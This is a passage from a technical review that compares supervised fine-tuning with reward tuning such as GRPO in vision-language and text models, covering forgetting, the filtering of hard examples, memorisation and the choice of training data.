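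The comparison with SFT has its own problems. SFT used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's, which matters given the CIFAR result. GRPO also learned less on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 41.3% with GRPO and to 62.2% with SFT, so GRPO probably stayed closer to the starting model on this task partly because it learned less.

Luo and colleagues suspected that older test collections make forgetting look milder, because the model may have seen similar data in pretraining. They chose five datasets from 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL on them in sequence. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average accuracies in per cent were these:

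| | Just after training on each task | At the end of the sequence | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

The model forgot less with reward tuning than with SFT, but it still forgot a lot. Its average over 11 other tests of general ability also fell, from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT. Phan, Yang and colleagues likewise report in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that open reasoning models can lose basic skills such as perception after long reward tuning without regularisation.

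Luo and colleagues say that the usual KL penalty slows learning without reliably reducing forgetting across model sizes, although at this size it added 3.7 points to final accuracy. Their own method discourages changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. It preserved the model's behaviour on those tasks far better than either on-policy data alone or the KL penalty, which is measured on the new task.

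Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, show that the implicit effect leaves room for improvement even among correct answers. They divided 200 classes of ImageNet-R into ten groups and trained Qwen2-VL on one group after another, with five images per class. The model again forgot less with GRPO than with SFT, but it still forgot a considerable amount. Among answers that earned the full reward, some had drifted much further than others from the model's behaviour before it was trained on the current group.

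They then intervened in later groups whose sampled answers were all correct. Rewarding only the answers with low drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with high drift made it worse. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. But ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, so the intervention added a pull towards the earlier model, or a push away from it, that GRPO doesn't normally have. The experiment shows that drift can cause forgetting, but not that these answers caused the forgetting originally seen with GRPO.

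### What closeness can and cannot explain

Staying close to the starting model is a good explanation for why a tuned model keeps abilities it already had. It fits the results on ImageNet renditions, where GRPO lost less of the starting model's accuracy than SFT did. It would also explain why PPO failed to fix Chu and colleagues' overfitted navigation model, if reward tuning tends to keep a model near its starting point even when that starting point is poor.

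Staying close to the starting model can't by itself explain improvement over it. A model that doesn't change has a KL of zero and the same score as before. Li and colleagues' GRPO model had to change in a useful direction to improve on LISA's inference questions. Closeness may have helped by preserving its ability to draw inferences while it learned to place boxes more accurately, but something else in training had to produce the gain. The same applies to the robot that learned to recover from its own mistakes.

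Staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee success on new data either. In Berger and colleagues' X-ray experiment, accuracy on images from another institution fell despite a fairly strong KL penalty. The penalty limits how much the model changes on the training prompts, whether those changes carry over to other hospitals or merely suit one set of labels.

The regularisation account makes different predictions from the task-learning account. If only closeness to the starting model matters, SFT and reward-tuned models at the same distance from it should perform equally well, which a KL-matched comparison could test. SFT towards nearby targets should also do as well as reward tuning, as it did on the toy problem.

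The solution closest to the starting model does not have to be the one that follows the task goal. If a model already uses water as a cue for "crane", and the cue works on every training photograph, the smallest change that gives the right answers may be to rely on water a little more. Reward tuning could then strengthen a shortcut while preserving most of the model's old abilities.

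## Filtering: which examples and how much of each label reach the weights

GRPO may stay close to its starting model partly because it learns nothing from some of its training examples. Lu and colleagues think this filtering is the main reason GRPO generalises better than SFT, since it removes the examples that cause most of the harm to generalisation.

### When all eight answers get the same score

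Suppose a model samples eight answers for a photograph, and each answer scores 1 if it names the object correctly and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then gives the answers these advantages:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the scores don't change the model. SFT usually makes its largest updates where the model gave the label the lowest probability.

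GRPO's filter works by chance and has no fixed cut-off. If the model names an object correctly 5% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in 66% of groups. Most of the remaining groups contain one right answer with an advantage of 2.65, so GRPO does sometimes learn from hard photographs. For a model that answers with a bare class name, we can compare GRPO's average push towards the right name with SFT's push on the same photograph. In a group with k right answers, the ratio is

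√(k(8 − k)) / (8(1 − p)),

where p is the probability the model gives to the right name. Averaged over the possible values of k, the ratio is about 0.03 when p is 1%, 0.12 when p is 5% and 0.93 when p is 50%. This calculation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Even when GRPO doesn't skip a hard example, then, it usually gives it far less weight than SFT would.

The filter also depends on tied scores. If the reward is the IoU itself, eight boxes will rarely get exactly the same score, so the model will learn something from nearly every image under GRPO. If training includes a KL penalty, as it did in the photograph study, the penalty still applies to the skipped photographs and can move the model back towards its starting point.

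### Training on easy, medium and hard examples separately

To find out how hard examples affect SFT, Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model for every training example. They called an example easy if all eight were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 49.0% of the ImageNet photographs were easy, 37.5% medium and 13.5% hard. In RefCOCO, the grounding dataset, only 5.6% of examples were hard.

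They cut the three groups to equal size and gave a separate copy of the model 100 steps of SFT on each. For grounding, they trained on RefCOCO and used two OOD tests: LISA's inference questions and Ref-L4, a newer benchmark whose phrases and images differ from RefCOCO's. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Model and test | Start | SFT on easy | SFT on medium | SFT on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ImageNet (ID) | 78.26 | 79.22 | 85.52 | 85.34 |
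| 7B, ImageNet-R | 57.32 | 59.37 | 58.67 | 43.25 |
| 7B, ImageNet-A | 41.13 | 42.16 | 42.49 | 34.93 |
| 7B, RefCOCO (ID) | 85.04 | 86.02 | 87.05 | 86.54 |
| 7B, Ref-L4 | 69.25 | 70.73 | 71.32 | 69.68 |
| 7B, LISA | 68.70 | 70.27 | 69.84 | 67.73 |
| 3B, ImageNet (ID) | 76.62 | 76.20 | 80.36 | 81.16 |
| 3B, ImageNet-R | 60.51 | 60.00 | 59.13 | 51.17 |
| 3B, ImageNet-A | 31.94 | 33.30 | 32.94 | 26.90 |
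| 3B, RefCOCO (ID) | 88.44 | 89.17 | 89.45 | 88.25 |
| 3B, Ref-L4 | 73.45 | 74.42 | 73.61 | 72.11 |
| 3B, LISA | 64.84 | 64.78 | 64.72 | 61.34 |

The medium and hard photographs make an unusually fair comparison because training on either brought the 7B model to about 85.4% accuracy on new ImageNet photographs, so neither model had fitted the task less. Yet the hard examples lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 14.07 points, while the medium ones raised it by 1.35.

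The effect is much weaker for grounding. Hard examples lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 3.5 points on LISA and 1.3 on Ref-L4. The 7B model lost 1 point on LISA and gained slightly on Ref-L4. The grounding groups were small because few RefCOCO examples are hard. For the 7B model, each group had roughly 540 examples, so 100 training steps went through its examples about three times.

### Leaving the hard examples out

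Lu and colleagues then ran SFT for 600 steps on the medium examples alone, and on the easy and medium examples together. They compared these models with ordinary SFT and GRPO, both trained on everything for the same number of steps. Every run began from the same model, so its scores can be added to the table. These are the 7B results:

| | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | LISA | Average of the four OOD tests |
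|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.26 | 57.32 | 41.13 | 69.25 | 68.70 | 59.10 |
| SFT on everything | 93.70 | 49.58 | 39.14 | 72.15 | 69.60 | 57.62 |
| GRPO on everything | 90.80 | 51.38 | 43.65 | 71.60 | 71.29 | 59.48 |
| SFT on medium | 92.22 | 55.79 | 42.49 | 73.20 | 70.14 | 60.41 |
| SFT on easy and medium | 91.44 | 55.90 | 44.57 | 73.40 | 70.51 | 61.10 |

The paper lists the last average as 62.10, but the four scores beside it average 61.10, so SFT without hard examples leads GRPO by 1.6 points, not the claimed 2.6. The ranking was the same for the 3B model, whose average was 57.7 at the start, 56.5 after ordinary SFT, 58.3 after GRPO, 59.0 after SFT on medium examples, and 59.4 after SFT on easy and medium examples.

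GRPO's average is only 0.4 points above the 7B model's starting point. On ImageNet-R, GRPO lowered the score, though by less than ordinary SFT did. SFT without the hard examples lost only 1.4 points there, and the 3B model gained 1.2. Leaving out hard examples mainly prevents losses. Even SFT on medium examples raised the 7B model's ImageNet-R score only temporarily; it was up after 100 steps but below its starting level after 600.

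Making hard examples just 5% of the 7B model's training set lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.5 points on ImageNet-A, compared with using none. Hard examples also produced the largest gradients throughout SFT, so each one changed the model's weights more than an easy or medium example did.

Filtering also helped in other settings. With MiniCPM-V-4, another open VLM, SFT on medium examples matched SFT on all examples on ordinary photographs, at 89.3%. On ImageNet-R it scored 59.7%, compared with 48.6% for SFT on all examples and 56.7% for GRPO. With 100,000 photographs from 200 classes, SFT on medium examples beat GRPO on ImageNet-R by 4.3 points for the 3B model but only 0.8 for the 7B model. Including the time needed to sort the examples, it was 4.9 times as fast as GRPO on ImageNet and 3.2 times as fast on RefCOCO.

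All of these runs used LoRA. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the gap between SFT and GRPO on ImageNet-R became much larger:

| | SFT on everything | GRPO on everything | SFT on medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28.38 | 46.68 | 46.84 |
| 3B | 34.99 | 50.61 | 45.03 |

GRPO led ordinary SFT by 18 points for the 7B model and 16 for the 3B model, compared with 2 and 3 points when using LoRA. Filtering closed the whole gap for the 7B model and about two-thirds of it for the 3B model. If these tests used the same 100 classes as before, all the models, including those tuned with GRPO, finished well below where they started.

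I would be cautious about the size of these gaps. Lu and colleagues don't describe a separate learning rate search for training all the parameters. SFT's forgetting depended strongly on the learning rate in *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, so a lower rate might have prevented much of the damage here without any filtering.

### What makes an example hard

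"Hard" in this study means only that none of eight sampled answers matched the label. The match had to be exact apart from capital letters, so a model that answers "cup" for a photograph labelled "mug" is marked wrong, just like one that answers "giraffe". An example may also be hard because the photograph contains two objects and the label names one, because the object is tiny or half hidden, or because the label is wrong. Lu and colleagues say the hard examples are often noisy or ambiguous, or need complex spatial reasoning, as with the phrase "wine glass near bread basket".

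Wrong labels can't be the main explanation for the ImageNet results. SFT on hard examples alone raised the 7B model's accuracy on new photographs by 7 points, which would be surprising if their labels were mostly random errors. Many of the labels must have taught the model something useful for the ID test, such as which of two similar names ImageNet uses. That knowledge might not help much with drawings.

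Hard examples may also come disproportionately from a few easily confused classes. Lu and colleagues made the three groups equal in size but don't report balancing them by class. A model trained mostly on a few classes might overuse their names, which would lower its accuracy on drawings of other classes. Per-class accuracy would show whether this happened.

A wrong label's effect on GRPO depends on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), a study of text-only reasoning, calls a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it in its samples and "inactive" if it can't. If a photograph of a spaniel has the label "teapot", the model will almost never answer "teapot", so GRPO skips the photograph. If the label is a similar breed, the model will sometimes give that answer and earn a reward for it.

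GRPO's filter protects a model much better from implausible labels than from plausible ones, which helps to explain why the text-only Llama model described earlier fitted corrupted answers so quickly. The corrupted answers were the model's own most frequent mistakes, so it sampled them often. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found clear harm from wrong answers in text-only mathematics. Five modified versions of GRPO did no better than the original on the noisy data. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, models trained on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving.

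### Why matching GRPO doesn't prove the explanation

When filtered SFT matches GRPO's accuracy, leaving out hard examples is enough to reach that accuracy, but GRPO may have reached it another way. In text-only experiments, Hou and colleagues closed the same kind of gap by giving SFT as many sampled answers as RL. Since either change to SFT can make it match reward tuning, a match alone isn't enough to identify the cause of the gap.

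If GRPO were simply SFT with a filter, the two methods should also do well and badly on the same tests. With LoRA, the 7B model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet-R after SFT on medium examples than after GRPO. On LISA, GRPO did better than both kinds of filtered SFT at both model sizes, though by at most 1.6 points. With all parameters trained, GRPO led by 5.6 points for the 3B model. Some of these differences are probably noise, since Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs and GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply partway through training on both Ref-L4 and ImageNet-R.

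The two filters also select different examples. Lu and colleagues chose the medium examples once, using the starting model, whereas GRPO's filter depends on the model's success rate on each photograph at that point in training. Later in training, many photographs that were medium at the start have become easy, and some hard ones have become solvable.

Filtering might work by regularising the model. Hard examples produce the largest gradients, so leaving them out should keep the model closer to its starting point. Lu and colleagues measured the gradients but not the KL divergence of the finished models, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

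Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used a text-only model to test the stronger claim that a supervised method given the same examples would recover GRPO's advantage. The task was a synthetic counting problem with a whole-number answer. The supervised method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many answers from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and uses them as SFT targets. Chaudhry trained models on either 100 prompts of mixed difficulty or only the 73 of them that the starting model had solved one to seven times out of eight.

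On new problems of the same kind, the starting model scored 67.3%. After training on the 73 prompts, models averaged 77.8% with GRPO and 66.9% with rejection sampling, and GRPO led by at least 10 points in all three pairs of runs. Poor settings probably don't explain rejection sampling's lower score, because Chaudhry ran 27 trials to tune its settings and none to tune GRPO's. Before training, Chaudhry had predicted that restricting the prompts would give rejection sampling most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the 73 prompts than on all 100, though Chaudhry considers this difference too small to conclude that the restriction hurt.

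GRPO scored about the same on both sets of prompts, as one would expect if it already ignored most of the other 27. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GRPO filters its examples, but not that filtering explains its advantage. Part of that advantage seems to come from sampling fresh answers, since rejection sampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points when Chaudhry repeated it for three rounds, drawing new answers from the latest model.

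None of this contradicts what Lu and colleagues found about hard ImageNet labels. Rejection sampling already leaves out the hardest prompts, because it has no correct answer to keep when the starting model never solves a prompt. All of its targets are answers the model produced itself, whereas the hard ImageNet labels were ones the model had failed to produce in eight attempts. Chaudhry's main result also concerns how much a model improves on ID problems. On longer OOD problems, 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' answers reached the length limit and counted as wrong, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion about OOD accuracy.

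Reward tuning doesn't always work well on hard examples either. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), the task was to find the object that would serve a person's intention. Reward tuning only on examples that the SFT model had failed lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 60.8% over 500 steps, and randomly chosen examples gave better results. The researchers then left out examples with no correct sampled answer and reduced the share of other hard ones. The need for this extra filtering suggests that reward tuning's own filter isn't fully effective.

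Lu and colleagues also report a case where filtering helped SFT even though GRPO did no better than ordinary SFT. They trained on school science and mathematics questions with images, using worked solutions from a larger model as the SFT targets. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7B model scored 53.9% after ordinary SFT, 53.1% after GRPO and 55.3% after SFT on medium examples. SFT on the model's own correct answers, which also excludes questions it never gets right, reached only 53.2%. Filtering therefore seems to be a useful way to improve SFT, whether or not it explains GRPO's robustness.

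### How much a score reveals about a label

GRPO also learns less than SFT about the label of each example it does use. If a photograph has one of 100 equally likely labels, seeing the label provides log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of information. A right-or-wrong score provides at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per answer, where p is the chance that the answer is right. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.29 when it is 5% and 0.08 when it is 1%, which is the success rate of blind guessing among 100 classes. When the model never succeeds, the score provides no information, and these are the examples that GRPO skips.

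The difference is greater when the target is long. A worked solution of 200 tokens can contain hundreds of bits, many of them about one author's choice of words. SFT trains the model on all of them, while a right-or-wrong score for a complete answer still provides at most 1 bit. This is a good reason to expect SFT models to reproduce training text word for word more often than reward-tuned models do.

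The argument limits only how fast a model can memorise labels. Suppose the labels are random and a model guesses evenly among 100 classes. With eight answers per photograph, it has a 7.7% chance of guessing a photograph's label correctly at least once per pass through the data, so the first success takes about 13 passes on average. GRPO then raises that label's probability, which makes further successes more likely. With enough passes, the model could memorise the whole training set.

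A pretrained model doesn't guess every label equally often, though. If it gives "teapot" a probability of one in a million for the spaniel, it would need about 125,000 passes to produce that answer once. Sampling is a much stricter limit than the number of bits for absurd labels like this, but there is hardly any limit for a plausible wrong label that the model already gives half the time.

Low information per answer doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a rule such as "water means crane" takes very little information to specify. The argument is about labels specific to individual examples, which are a different problem from the losses on ImageNet-R.

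### Direct measurements of memorisation

The direct measurements come from text-only models. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. During tuning, they scored its outputs with a reward model, a separate network trained on code completions labelled good or bad. They counted an example as memorised if the tuned model reproduced its continuation almost exactly but a control model that had not trained on that example did not.

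A model fine-tuned directly on a set of synthetic programs memorised 17.6% of them. When the researchers instead used the programs to train the reward model, and only their prompts for reward tuning, the tuned model memorised 0.9%. They describe the reward as a low-information signal, which fits the calculation above.

They also tested whether reward tuning makes a model memorise its prompts. After 70 passes through the data, the model could continue fewer than 0.5% of the prompts from their opening tokens, even with the weakest KL penalty they tried. But reward tuning raises the probability of the model's answers, not of the prompts, so this result is little evidence about whether a model would memorise the labels used to score those answers.

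Memorisation from an earlier stage was more persistent. Of 319 programs the model had memorised during SFT, between 43% and 47% were still memorised after reward tuning. In a related test, the model completed 54.8% of programs with file paths containing invented personal details. Reward tuning left this figure unchanged with a strong KL penalty and lowered it to 12.6% with a weak one. Staying close to the starting model can therefore preserve what it has memorised along with its useful abilities. Many VLM experiments, including those of Lu and colleagues and Chu and colleagues, begin reward tuning after SFT.

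Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, compared SFT and reward-tuned versions of OLMo 2, a family of text-only models whose training data are public. They tested both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose training portion was in the models' training data. The accuracies in per cent, with one attempt per problem, were:

| Model | Training problems | New problems | Gap (points) |
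|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 21.48 | 17.75 | 3.7 |
| 7B, reward-tuned | 80.18 | 74.27 | 5.9 |
| 13B, SFT | 70.73 | 64.90 | 5.8 |
| 13B, reward-tuned | 85.73 | 81.02 | 4.7 |
| 32B, SFT | 79.88 | 75.55 | 4.3 |
| 32B, reward-tuned | 90.12 | 87.64 | 2.5 |

By the usual definition of overfitting, the reward-tuned version overfitted more at 7B and less at the larger sizes. But the accuracies differ too much to compare the gaps well in percentage points. On the log-odds scale used earlier for effective robustness, the gap is wider after reward tuning at 7B and 13B and about the same at 32B. With 1,319 problems in each set, differences this small may be due to chance.

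Ye and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the SFT models rely more on memorisation, especially at 7B. They point out that the 7B SFT model did better on MetaMath, another set of problems from its training data, than on new GSM8K problems, while the reverse was true of the reward-tuned model. But MetaMath and GSM8K may differ in difficulty, so the gap between the training and test portions of GSM8K is better evidence. That gap doesn't suggest that reward tuning reduces overfitting, although reward tuning clearly made the models much better at the problems.

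No published test appears to have trained VLMs on random labels with both SFT and reward tuning, then counted how many labels each model memorised. The closest test is in *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025), which used GRPO to train a model to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. The starting model scored 45.0%. After GRPO, accuracy was 55.0% with correct annotations, 53.6% when half were wrong and 47.0% when all were. Making half the annotations wrong lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, as one would expect if the model rarely gave the answers in the wrong annotations and so was rarely rewarded for them. But accuracy doesn't measure how many of the wrong annotations the model learned, which a test with planted labels could count directly.

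## Data: varied prompts, reasoning text and the model's own answers

Removing hard examples is only one way to improve the data for SFT. An SFT baseline can also do badly if it has too few examples, if every prompt contains the same instruction, or if the target answers lack reasoning or are unlike anything the model would write itself. In reward tuning, the model writes its own answers, can reason before it gives them, and tries each question several times. If SFT gets only one answer per question, with no reasoning, the comparison tests differences in data as well as in training method.

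### Fixed and varied prompts

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* examined this with two text-only tasks: Chu and colleagues' card game, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The prompts named the cards in words and showed the Sokoban grid as typed symbols.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. During training, the Sokoban moves were "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. Some tests gave the moves new names or the cards new values. Others made the problems harder, with a larger grid, a second box, numbers from 14 to 19 or a fifth card.

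With bare answers as targets, SFT showed the usual failure when the moves had new names: success rose briefly early in training and then fell to zero. To find out why, the researchers built a "fake" test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. Llama solved 90% of the fake Sokoban puzzles, nearly matching its 92% under the training conditions. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new names. In the card game, Llama similarly scored 68% on the fake test and 71% under the training conditions. Qwen, however, scored only 1% on the fake card test, so its failures on new card values must have had another cause.

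A model can ignore an instruction that never changes during training without doing any worse, so the researchers varied the instructions. Each Sokoban prompt named the four moves with random words and explained what they meant, and the card prompts gave the picture cards values such as 7, 8 or 9. In separate runs, the researchers added written reasoning to the targets. They took it from the correct answers of another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had reward-tuned on each task.

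The tables give success rates in per cent, with Qwen first and Llama second. The GRPO models had a brief round of SFT on reasoning text before reward tuning.

| Sokoban | Training conditions | Moves named 1 to 4 | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 35 / 30 | 19 / 8 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 33 / 18 | 9 / 12 |
| SFT, reasoning text | 100 / 99 | 80 / 43 | 57 / 58 | 28 / 24 |
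| SFT, both | 100 / 99 | 98 / 95 | 58 / 58 | 40 / 30 |
| GRPO | 90 / 43 | 69 / 28 | 36 / 5 | 10 / 2 |

| Card game | Training conditions | Picture cards count as 5 | Picture cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT, reasoning text | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
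| SFT, both | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
| GRPO | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

The researchers conclude that varied prompts let SFT transfer to new instructions, that reasoning text lets it transfer to harder problems, and that SFT with both matches or beats RL. This conclusion fits the Sokoban results better than the card game results. In the card game, varied prompts alone hardly helped when the picture cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule Chu and colleagues tested. That rule introduces numbers above 10, which never appeared in training, so the model has to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as follow the instruction. Reasoning text raised success on this test to 86% even with a fixed prompt.

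SFT with both changes beat GRPO on every test except the five-card test with Llama. However, the GRPO baseline had handicaps. In Sokoban, the reward gave full marks only for the move that a search program had chosen, so it measured agreement with a label, not success at the puzzle. Llama reached only 43% under the training conditions, which makes its low scores on the other Sokoban tests hard to interpret. The researchers also don't describe a GRPO run with varied prompts. They chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score across all the tests, including those with changed conditions, which a developer couldn't do without examples of the new conditions.

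They also tested whether keeping the model close to its starting point would work as well as varied prompts. A strong penalty on changes to Llama's parameters raised success with numbered moves from 0% to 62%, but lowered success under the training conditions from 92% to 77%. Varied prompts gave 91% in both cases. In the card game, no penalty they tried brought Llama above 18% when picture cards counted as 5. Their results for a penalty on KL divergence are less reliable, because two rows of Sokoban scores are identical for Qwen and Llama, which looks like a copying error.

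### What kind of reasoning text helps

Ren and colleagues varied the targets more systematically, again with text-only models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics questions, with answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One dataset included the larger model's long exploratory reasoning, and another kept only the final worked solutions. A third used human solutions to the same questions, many of them short or with missing steps. A fourth replaced the mathematics with Countdown, a simple number game, but included long reasoning. The scores in per cent were:

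| SFT targets | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without it | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Number game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

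All four runs used the same SFT loss, but a researcher would have concluded that SFT damages general ability after trying only the human solutions, and the opposite after trying only the long reasoning. The number game contains little mathematical knowledge, so its benefit probably came from habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

These gains depended on training for long enough. The table shows results after eight passes through the long reasoning text. After one pass, gains on some OOD tests were small and instruction following got worse. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples also gave better results than one pass through 20,000, scoring 59.9% versus 46.8% on the science test.

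The model's strength also mattered. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse after training on the same long reasoning. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than the 14B model but was initially weaker at reasoning, gained less than 1 point in mathematics from training on the number game.

Training on long reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. When Ren and colleagues tested such requests, 67.3% of responses after this training contained text that justified helping, for instance by supposing an educational purpose. The figure was 31.0% after training on the solutions alone and 6.3% for the starting model. So training that improves transfer to other reasoning tasks can also make a model less safe.

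SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same questions and the same number of updates. Results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues caution that the two methods used different amounts of computation. SFT also trained on reasoning from a larger model, whereas GRPO was limited to what the 14B model could produce.

### The same question for vision-language models

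Yu, He and colleagues (2025) provide the closest test with images in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained four Qwen VLMs on questions about geometry, charts, diagrams and science. The SFT set had about 50,000 examples with reasoning text, and the reward-tuning set had about 30,000 from the same sources. The reasoning came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, models at least as large as the ones being trained, and the researchers kept only correct answers.

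They used GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and keeps sampling until it has groups with both right and wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of maths questions with images.

| Model | Start | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
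| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT did about 2 points better than GRPO with the three weaker models, but both forms of reward tuning did better than SFT with the strongest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weak models getting most questions wrong, which leaves few correct answers for reward tuning to reinforce. A round of SFT first produces more of them, which would explain why SFT followed by DAPO worked so well for the 2B model.

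The 2B model gained only 2.7 points from SFT, compared with more than 8 for the two models in the middle. SFT beat GRPO on the 2B model mainly because GRPO achieved even less. These results are compatible with Ren and colleagues' finding that weak models learn little from long reasoning.

SFT also needed fewer questions. With 2,000 examples, it matched or beat reward tuning with 20,000. But each SFT example contained a complete line of reasoning, usually from a model stronger than the student, while each answer sampled in reward tuning produced only a score. This advantage may disappear if a developer has no stronger model to supply the reasoning.

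These results contradict the idea that SFT generally harms a VLM, since it raised average accuracy for all four models. They are weaker evidence about robustness, because the test questions were much like the training questions and the images did not change in any particular way. In the study's main test of transfer, from images to text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on image questions did better on text-only benchmarks with SFT than with GRPO. Yu and colleagues add that reasoning text very different from the starting model's own can severely damage generalisation, so this result may depend on training Qwen models on the outputs of other Qwen models.

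### Whose answers, and how many

Hou and colleagues directly tested how the source of the training answers affects text-only models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and measured its average score on 12 general reasoning tests outside mathematics. Reward tuning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they took answers from either a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or the reward-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

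| Source of SFT answers | One correct answer per question | As many answers as reward tuning used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The reward-tuned model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The larger datasets contained about 138,000 answers, or roughly eight for each training question. Answers close to the student's own style worked better than the stronger model's, and using more of them closed the gap with reward tuning. About 98,000 of the answers were wrong, yet including them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that a solution with the wrong final answer can still contain useful steps.

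They also claim that SFT on the best mixture generalises better than RL, but the evidence for this is weak. The lead is 0.6 points, about the size of its standard error, and that error doesn't include variation between training runs. For a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the lead was 0.1 points. With both models, SFT generalised about as well as RL.

Answer formatting may account for part of the original gap. When SFT used one answer per question from the reward-tuned model, about three-quarters of its deficit came from two of the 12 tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing should score about 10%, but the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. A model that merely reasoned badly would rarely score that far below chance. More likely, the scoring program couldn't find an answer in its text.

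Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they cover more ways of solving a problem. They used a language model to label the solutions and found 138 methods, many of them rare. When they trained without the solutions that used rare methods, the tuned model used those methods less often on MMLU-Pro, and its correct answers using them fell from 108 to 40. This shows that the data influence which methods a model tries, but not how much of the overall improvement comes from rare methods.

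A proof for a very small model supports this explanation. Suppose a question has K correct methods. After SFT, the model generalises to any method that makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers. On problems that require methods with a share of 1/K or less, it gives the right answer at most half the time. With 100 methods, those thresholds are roughly 22% and 1%. Reward tuning learns all K methods equally, because every correct answer earns the same reward. But the proof assumes that pretraining has already linked each clue in a question to its correct answer, so the model only has to learn where to look. The guarantee for reward tuning doesn't hold when the model lacks that knowledge or never samples the right method.

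The two text-only studies had conflicting results on repetition. Ren and colleagues got better results from training repeatedly on a small set than from training once on a larger one, while Hou and colleagues found that repeating fewer answers did worse than using all of them once. The long reasoning in Ren and colleagues' data may take several passes to learn. There is also some doubt about the poor results from Qwen3-14B's answers, because Hou and colleagues used one pass for their main comparisons.

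### Correct answers from the starting model

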